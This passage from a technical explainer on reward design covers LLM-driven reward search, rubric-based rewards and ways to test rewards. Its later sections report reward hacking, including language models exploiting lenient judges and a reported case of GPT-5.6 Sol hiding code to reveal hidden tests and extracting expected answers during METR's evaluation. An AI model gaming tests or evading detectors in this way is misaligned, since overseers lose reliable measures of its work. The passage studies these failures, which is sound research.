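Gains shrank in later rounds, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the revisions mainly changed the weights. The researchers also measured how far each round's best reward was from the one supplied with the environment, after removing any potential-based shaping. A distance of 0 means that two rewards have the same best policies. On Meta-World, Eureka, RDA and CARD produced rewards at a distance of about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. The average distance rose slightly over the five rounds, even though the policies improved. The correlation between distance and benchmark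 score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo. The search therefore found better rewards without getting closer to the supplied one, which supports the view that reward design is not function fitting.

### What helps a search

The researchers then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- evaluating the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, and not simply the last one
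- summarising the feedback for the language model
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation.

Giving the model the environment's source code, adding tips on reward engineering and splitting the task into subtasks had no clear benefit. Using separate populations, as REvolve does, also had no clear benefit. The study covered only nine tasks, so some of these choices may have effects that it was too small to detect.

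With 16 candidates for Eureka, spreading them over several rounds instead of one made little difference on seven of ten Meta-World tasks. On the other three, which were harder, a single round did worst, so feedback between rounds does seem to help when the first attempts fail.

To test whether simple choices improve results when combined, the researchers started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. The last one, ERA-U, raised task success by 0.21 over RDA with five additions. The language model describes its design before writing code, and the search evaluates each policy at its own best point. The vision-language model receives the simulator's state as well as images, and it gives a continuous score twice. The search replaces its current best reward only when a new one beats it. ERA-S differs only in ranking candidates by the reward supplied with the environment,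 or by the success signal on Meta-World.

ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second across all 21 tasks, and their ranks stayed the same when the tasks used in development were excluded. ERA-U does not use the benchmark score during a search, but the researchers used that score to decide which configuration to keep. Every method solved one of the tasks. On the other 20, ERA-S had the highest average on 9 and ERA-U on 3, the two tied on 1, and older methods had the highest average on 7.

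### High scores and strange behaviour

Two researchers rated 257 clips of trained policies for completion and for naturalness, meaning whether the policy did the task in the way they expected. Their completion ratings followed the benchmark closely on Meta-World but not on the suites with more complicated bodies or with patients.

| Suite | Average benchmark score | Average human completion rating | Correlation |
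|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The low correlations have different causes. On Assistax, the raters gave scores that were too high because they could see the arm reach the patient but often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the right spot. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark's rewards were too high for unnatural movement. Nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two policies that the researchers wrote by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, earned comparable rewards.

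One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reward supplied with Assistax but at one point pressed on the simulated arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. None of the methods tested, including ERA-S and ERA-U, consistently produced behaviour that was both successful and natural on Assistax and HumanoidBench.

The study also compared a vision-language model's scores with the benchmark. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model was off by about 0.42 on the best policies, nearly twice as much as on weaker ones. The human raters were off by about 0.23 regardless of how good the policy was. A search that relies on the model therefore has the least accurate scores when choosing between good policies.

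There were only two raters, and both knew the purpose of the study. The comparison of methods used only one language model, whose training data may have included these public benchmarks. All the tasks involved robotic control, so the results may not apply to other kinds of task.

### Scoring without reward code

Some tasks have no useful simulator variables. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), Kwon, Xie and colleagues had a language model judge episodes of simple games and a negotiation task. The user describes the desired behaviour, such as bargaining stubbornly, or gives a few examples. After each episode, the model reads what happened and answers yes or no, and the program turns the answer into a reward of 1 or 0. The resulting agents followed the users' objectives better than agents whose rewards came from ordinary supervised learning on labelled examples. The reward is still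 sparse because it comes only at the end of an episode, so this works best when episodes are short.

People can also supply the judgements. Absolute scores are hard to give consistently, so engineers often ask which of two clips or answers is better and fit a reward model to the choices. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, is

P(A is preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where r is the number the reward model assigns. If r is 2 for A and 1 for B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.73. Training minimises cross-entropy, so the loss is 0.31 if the person did prefer A and 1.31 if they preferred B. A reward model can learn from a modest number of comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots this way, with human feedback on less than 1%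 of the agents' experience.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two numbers, so comparisons cannot show whether every reward is too high by the same amount. In the corridor, adding 0.2 to every reward would make wandering forever worth 2, more than the 1.2 for finishing from cell 3. The extra amount cancels out when a language model receives one reward per answer and the algorithm subtracts the group average, as GRPO does.

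Training against a fitted reward model also helps only up to a point. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which further training eventually lowered the score from a better reward model. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy matters most among the best answers, because training moves the policy towards them. The vision-language model in the human study was weakest in this range, where errors would matter most if the argument is right.

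### Using comparisons as a potential

One way to limit the harm from a bad judge is to use its opinion only as a potential. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, show a small vision-language model two camera images and a description of the goal, and ask which image is closer to it. They fit a score r to the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula and set

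Φ(s) = 0.9 · σ(r(s)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The potential is zero in terminal states. Everywhere else it stays below 0.9, which is less than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Whenever the score changes, the program recalculates the shaping rewards in the replay buffer.

The vision-language models, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, were inaccurate, choosing correctly between 48% and 75% of the time, depending on the task. Always choosing the same side would have been correct 49.5% of the time. In the four Meta-World tasks, the model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

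Shaping with these judgements still led to faster learning than the sparse reward alone on all five main tasks. When Müller and Kudenko added the fitted score directly to the task reward, it helped about as much on two tasks but interfered with learning on the other three. On two further tasks, where the labels were no better than guessing, the potential gave a slight improvement. Each result is an average of five runs.

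They also replaced the vision-language model with a program whose accuracy they could set. In one task, with 20 runs per setting, labels that were 60% correct were enough to speed up learning. When every label was wrong, agents at first did worse than with the sparse reward alone but still learned the task. The theorem on potential-based shaping predicts this result, which is a strong reason to prefer such shaping when the judge is unreliable. But it requires a task reward that already identifies success, and no such reward exists for bathing a patient gently.

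### Rubrics for written answers

Open-ended writing has no natural success signal either. A common approach is to give a language model acting as judge a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as

r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known mistake 0.9. One question was how much bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

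Suppose Answer A recommends 150 units and explains the risk, but shows no calculation. Answer B works through the calculation, discusses the patient's values and recommends giving all 780 units at once.

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes, in full |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | No |
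| Shows how to get 780, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | No | Half |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Says that the acidity is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | No |

Answer A states the formula's result without showing the steps, so it meets the criterion for the result but not the one for the working. Its reward is 3.6/5.3, or 0.68. A strict judge gives Answer B 2.0/5.3, or 0.38. A lenient judge also credits the half-met criterion, which raises Answer B to 0.51. If Answer A left out the formula, its reward would fall to 0.49, and the lenient judge would then score Answer B, the dangerous answer, above Answer A, the safe one.

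Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. Compared with judging without a rubric, this improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and by 7% on multiple-choice science questions.

In a further test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, training with plain scores from 1 to 10 gave 23.9%. Letting the judge compare each answer with a reference answer gave 31.7%, and a rubric written without reference answers gave 32.0%. A rubric written from reference answers gave 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% for rubrics written by people. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from expert knowledge, whether the judge gets it from a reference answer or a rubric. The rubric's importance labels mattered less, since removing them gave 38.8%, compared with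 37.2% for the full rubric in the same test.

The HealthBench figures are less convincing because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. The gain on multiple-choice questions is smaller but more trustworthy.

### How a model earns points without improving

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the judge makes mistakes. They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and, at regular intervals, had three stronger models check the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. The share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

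The judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, as the lenient judge did with Answer B. In the second, it gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in the third, it accepted a statement that was merely on the same topic. The better judge made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often.

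A stronger judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. Even with the stronger judge, models that used the rubric ranked the trained model's answers above the original model's, while models without it ranked them below. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. The model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria from physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long. Given only "My baby has a fever", the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The paper attributes the decline to computing the reward by adding up rubric points.

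The incentive to name more concrete items existed before any training. When the researchers edited the original model's answers, adding one such item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Cutting the answers by 42% did not restore the lost quality, so length alone did not cause the loss.

Their remedy is to group related criteria and give points only if the response meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, which the model meets independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If the reward is a sum over the criteria, raising any of these probabilities by 0.1 increases the expected reward by the same amount. With grouping, raising the lowest probability by 0.1 makes meeting all three 0.081 more likely, while raising one of the others by 0.1 adds only 0.018. The model therefore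 gains most by improving on the criterion it meets least often, much as the geometric mean rewarded the plasma controller most for improving what it did worst.

Each group also has a failure clause. In the bicarbonate example, a clause could cancel the points for the calculation if the answer recommends giving the full amount at once. With groups and clauses, the model scored 35.0 on HealthBench and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. Both scores are better than those from adding points, but still far below the original model's 54.1. Fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset, with no reinforcement learning, did at least as well on HealthBench and beat the original model on the physicians' criteria, though it lowered scores on two multiple-choice tests. Good example answers may therefore be the safer choice for medical advice. In conversation and creative writing, however, judges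 without a rubric ranked the rubric-trained model higher.

Other repairs change the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores each step on a random subset of the criteria, which makes it harder for the model to specialise in a few easy ones. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer separate good answers from bad. If all eight answers in a group meet a criterion, it adds the same amount to each reward, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's average. *RubricArmor* instead repairs the rubric before training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies these exploits under controlled conditions by giving the judge known biases and observing when the model starts to exploit them.

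It makes sense to use exact checks for the parts of an answer that allow them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study in which combining exact checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### What a person still supplies

Someone still has to write the task description, and small omissions matter. Müller and Kudenko had to tell their vision-language model that the light switch was on a panel above the stove, and which burner the robot should turn on. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also reports inaccurate task descriptions in its study.

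A person also has to choose the metric. Eureka needs one to select its rewards, and RDA needs one to check whether its vision-language model chose well. For written answers, this means collecting expert criteria or reference answers and keeping some of them out of training.

Finally, a person has to check how the trained agent behaves. In the robot study, the vision-language model scored clips in which the camera could not show the outcome, and the researchers noticed this only when they watched the clips themselves. Anyone checking a robot that touches patients needs its force readings as well as video.

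## Testing a reward and recognising its failures

A designer can find many faults in a reward with pencil and paper. Later tests take more time or compute, so it makes sense to check the reward on paper first, then compare it with a person's judgement, and only then train an agent on it.

### Four returns by hand

Suppose a car has to drive to an address 10 km away. Its reward is 1 for each kilometre it gets closer and −2 for a crash, which ends the episode. The designer works out, without discounting, what the car would earn by doing the task, standing still, looping and ending early:

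| Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|
| Drives to the address | 10 |
| Stays parked | 0 |
| Drives 5 km towards the address and back, ten times | 50 |
| Crashes halfway | 5 − 2 = 3 |

Driving in loops earns more than arriving because the reward subtracts nothing for driving away, the same fault that made the simulated bicycle ride in circles. Subtracting 1 for each kilometre driven in the wrong direction reduces the reward for each lap to 0. Crashing halfway also earns more than staying parked. A penalty of 6 would make crashing halfway worse than staying parked, but a car that crashes just before the address has already earned almost 10, so the penalty has to be at least 10.

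In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls looking for such mismatches the most powerful method he knows for finding a misaligned reward.

The order also has to hold with the discount factor used in training. Suppose the designer raises the penalty to 20. A car that drives for a minute at 60 km/h and then crashes has an undiscounted return of 1 − 20 = −19. But with ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, the crash is 600 steps away and its penalty is discounted to 0.24% of its value. The discounted return from the start is about 0.17 − 0.05 = 0.12, so crashing again scores higher than staying parked. With γ = 0.999, the return is about −10.

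### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks of this kind in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and applied them to 19 papers on self-driving cars. They studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly with help from the people who wrote them. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

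| Check | What to look for | Result or example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers shaped their rewards. None of the 8 studied in detail discussed a guarantee |
| 2. Wrong order | A worse episode earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards favoured crashing halfway over staying parked |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | Driving pays even when crashes are frequent | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
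| 4. Loopholes | Trained agents repeat unwanted behaviour that pays | A racing car always kept to the centre of the track |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Something people care about has no term | A reward for progress that ignores passenger comfort |
| 6. Redundant outcomes | Two terms count the same thing | Penalties for crashes and for repair costs |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the agent did well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
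| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits the full reward, discount factor, step length or ending conditions | 9 of 10 papers |

Crashing often scored higher because rewards for speed or progress add up on every step, while the penalty for a crash applies only once. One reward function gave up to 1 per step for speed and subtracted 10 for a crash. If the simulator ran at 30 steps per second, as Knox and colleagues assume, the crash penalty cancelled out the reward from a third of a second of fast driving.

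These rewards were written for simulators, one of them a racing game, so nobody was in danger. The calculations also rest on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, though Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same conclusions. They found no catastrophic loopholes, perhaps because trial and error had already removed them.

Even a sensible progress term can fail the second check. Suppose a taxi's reward is the fraction of the route it covers. A taxi that always stops halfway and one that cancels half its trips but completes the rest both average 0.5, although Knox and colleagues would rather book the second.

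### How much risk the reward accepts

A reward that ranks every crash below staying parked may still accept far too many crashes. To find out how many, the designer looks for the indifference point, the probability p of arriving safely at which setting out and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(arrives) + (1 − p) · G(crashes).

Suppose the reward is +1 per km and −100 per crash. A safe 10 km trip earns 10, a crash halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95, and staying parked earns 0. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of a safe trip is p = 95/105 ≈ 0.905, or 9.5 safe trips for each crash. The car covers 95 km on the safe trips and 5 km on the one that ends in a crash, so driving breaks even at one crash per 100 km, and a car that crashes every 101 km still earns more than a parked one.

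Knox and colleagues compared the published rewards with estimates based on police-reported crashes in the United States. The most cautious reward broke even at 1.02 km per crash, which they put at 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. This implies roughly 2,000 km per crash for the drunk teenagers. Sober ones would manage about 75,000 km, since the estimate assumes that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37. With +1 per km, matching a sober teenager would take a crash penalty of about 75,000, and the penalty of 100 accepts 20 times as many crashes as a drunk one causes. (Police reports leave out many small bumps, so these figures are rough.)

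Another reward in the survey, for crossing an intersection, gave +1 for getting across, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. Waiting until the 20-second limit scores −1, a quick crossing scores 0.8, and a crash halfway through scores −10.1. Trying to cross therefore has a higher expected reward than waiting if the chance of success is above about 0.835, even though nearly one attempt in six may end in a crash.

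If the penalty for a collision is very large, an agent that crashes on every trip early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the driving improves. The designer also has to check whether the learning algorithm changes the penalty, for example by clipping it. In an example from Knox's slides, the rewards are −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving, which clipping would turn into −1 and +1.

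### Agreement with a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a single number for how well a reward agrees with a person, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some episodes, the designer ranks the same episodes by their return, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

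P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties, so it also runs from −1 to 1.

In their example, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash, for an expected return of 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking matches people's preferences on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

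If the crash had a return of −90, the gamble would be worth 0, the same as staying parked, and the coefficient would be 5/√(6 × 5) ≈ 0.91. At −100, the gamble would be worth −1 and the coefficient would reach 1.

Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the coefficient as long as the episodes in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Muslimani and colleagues also advise choosing episodes that differ clearly in behaviour, such as episodes from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, the grid where the agent must drink before it can eat, coefficients computed from 12 episodes correlated strongly with those computed from 1,200.

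They tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who were asked several times to choose the better of two Hungry Thirsty rewards. Every participant worked under three conditions: seeing only the rewards, seeing the rewards with their coefficients, and seeing the rewards, the coefficients and a plot comparing the rankings. In all three, they could consult a ranking of 12 episodes that supposedly came from a domain expert. A choice counted as correct if Q-learning, Sarsa and a variant of Sarsa did better on average with the chosen reward.

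| Shown to participants | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not. The researchers produced the "expert" ranking from the task metric. The study is good evidence that people choose better with an accurate summary than with four numbers, but it doesn't test what happens when a real expert makes mistakes or has to spend hours ranking episodes.

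The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight, so ranking a crash above staying parked lowers it no more than reversing two nearly equal drives. A designer should check which pairs are reversed as well as the coefficient itself.

### What to log during training

Once training starts, the designer should plot the task metric and each reward term separately, because the total reward can rise even when the robot isn't learning the full task. The cube reward, for example, has terms for reaching, lifting and holding. If the average total over 200 steps rises from 8 to 19 but all 19 points come from reaching, which can earn at most 20, the robot has only learned to hover beside the cube.

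Knox's slides recommend writing the shaping reward as a separate function and plotting the return with and without it. A few patterns in such plots deserve attention:

- The training return keeps rising while the task metric falls. The agent has probably found something that pays better than the task.
- Episodes get longer until most reach the time limit, which suggests looping or hovering.
- Episodes get shorter without more successes. The agent may be ending them early to avoid a penalty on each step.
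- An exploration bonus stays high although the agent visits no new places, as happened with the noisy screen.
- Every curve is flat from the start, so the reward gives the agent nothing to learn from.

A gap between the curves isn't always bad. If an exploration bonus fades as planned, the total return may fall while the agent gets better at the task.

### What to check afterwards

Next, somebody has to watch the agent. If a failure occurs in 2% of episodes, watching 20 random ones has only about a 33% chance of revealing it. It is more efficient to start with the episodes that have the highest training return and those that have a high return but a low task score.

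Odd behaviour can come from a flawed reward or from a failure to learn, and Knox and colleagues suggest a way to tell which. The designer takes an episode with the odd behaviour, imagines the smallest change that would remove it, and calculates the return for both versions. If the original earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. If the edited version earns more, the agent has failed to learn behaviour that the reward already ranks higher, so changing the reward may be the wrong repair.

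The designer should then repeat the training with different random seeds. If one run in five fails, three runs will all succeed about half the time, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The designer should also vary the algorithm and discount factor, because Booth and colleagues found that rankings of rewards hardly carried over from one setting to another.

The last test needs a measure that played no part in the tuning. Suppose a designer compares 40 rewards that all lead to a true success rate of 70%, and tests each trained agent on 50 episodes. The best will score about 84% by luck alone. Testing the winner on new episodes removes this error, but it cannot reveal failures that the metric doesn't measure. Finding those requires a different kind of measure. For example, human ratings exposed unnatural movement in high-scoring simulated humanoids, and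 a rubric-trained medical model's score fell by more than half when it was judged on physicians' criteria.

### What theory allows

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that it is rarely possible to prove in advance that a surrogate is safe to optimise. The paper defines a surrogate and a true reward as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the surrogate is unhackable, and improving the agent's return under it can never lower the true return.

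In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the surrogate rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks them the other way round, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the surrogate rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, the two rewards never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders, so the pair is not hackable.

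The surrogate is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns a surrogate reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time earns a surrogate reward of only 0.9 but a true reward of 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in general. If every stochastic policy is allowed, a surrogate is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two rewards use genuinely different weights, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal for the surrogate are considered. A useful unhackable surrogate always exists for a finite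 set of policies if at least two of them behave differently, but the policies a neural network can represent don't form a small fixed list.

But the definition doesn't account for the size of the loss. The balloon reward with a cliff at 50 km is hackable because it gives a higher return for spending 90% of the time in range and the rest just outside than for spending 91% in range and the rest 600 km away. The loss is only one percentage point of time in range, and a high return still guarantees a lot of time in range.

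Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts even policies with a low surrogate return and a high true return, which training is unlikely to find. A hackable reward also need not lead to hacking in practice. The theorem is mainly a reason for designers not to expect a proof of safety, so most of the evidence has to come from the policies that training produces.

### Better learners, worse results

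In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether stronger learners exploit faulty rewards more. They wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and trained neural networks of different sizes on them. The true reward fell with five of the nine, and with four of those it fell suddenly as the networks grew.

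In one traffic test, a car controlled by a neural network had to merge onto a motorway. The aim was a short average journey time, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, so nobody on the motorway had to slow down. For example, if 21 cars all drive at 25 metres per second after the merge, the average speed is 25. If one car waits forever and the other 20 drive at 30, the average is 28.6.

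The two rewards were negatively correlated across episodes, so comparing them would have exposed this case. But elsewhere in the study, agents exploited rewards that were positively correlated with the true ones. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller network. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

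The researchers chose the flaws, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. Some of the failures are also debatable. In the insulin test, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk further but used more insulin, which counted as worse because the true reward was cost. Still, a reward that passed its tests with a small network or a short run needs testing again with a larger network or a longer run.

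### When the tests themselves fail

A task metric can have loopholes too, as METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

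METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

METR usually counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The first and last figures come from the same attempts, so the roughly 24-fold difference between them is due entirely to how cheating was scored.

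This was an evaluation, not a training run, and METR notes that the wording of the prompts can affect how often a model cheats. But anyone who trains a model on unit tests must also decide whether to count such attempts as successes, and doing so would reward the model for cheating.

Penalising every cheat that a detector finds has its own danger, because the model may learn to avoid the detector. METR warns that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer visible faults. It regards it as a good sign that OpenAI does not train against the model's written reasoning, which leaves less pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. A designer can apply the same idea by keeping at least one detector out of training. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.)

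### Repairing the reward

Sometimes a reward is mostly right but too high for a few actions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposes keeping the designer's reward r and learning a correction g, so that the agent trains on r + g. A person compares pairs of episodes, one from the trained agent and one from a reference policy, such as an older controller, and picks the better one.

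If r already ranks a pair of episodes correctly, the method keeps the correction close to zero for both. If r ranks them wrongly, the method tends to lower the reward for the worse episode rather than raise it for the better one, because most known cases of reward hacking involve too much reward for bad behaviour. The agent then trains on the corrected reward, and the process repeats.

On test problems from Pan and colleagues, this method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a whole reward from preferences, and needed far fewer comparisons. However, the comparisons came from a simulated person, and the method needs a reference policy whose episodes provide a useful contrast.

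The table lists the failures a designer is most likely to meet.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Training return rises while the task metric falls | A term pays for something other than the task | Find the term that grew, then remove it, make it potential-based or correct it with preferences |
| The agent loops or hovers until time runs out | It can collect the same progress reward repeatedly | Use a potential and give one reward for completion |
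| The agent crashes or quits early | Ending the episode costs less than continuing | Raise the failure penalty or reduce the penalty per step |
| The agent refuses to move | The failure penalty is too large for a beginner | Start from a better policy or raise the penalty gradually |
| Every curve stays flat | Success is too rare or too heavily discounted | Add shaping or exploration, or raise γ |
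| The bonus stays high but the agent finds nothing new | The bonus rewards randomness | Reward improvement in prediction or use a fixed random target |
| The reward works with only one algorithm or discount factor | Reward overfitting | Tune and compare rewards across several settings |
| Some seeds fail completely | Unlucky exploration or unstable updates | Run more seeds and check the size of the rewards |
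| The task metric is high but the behaviour looks wrong | The metric omits part of the task | Correct the metric first, then the reward |
| A judge's score rises but an independent measure falls | The agent exploits the judge's errors | Repair the rubric or tests, stop training earlier, and keep a separate judge for evaluation |
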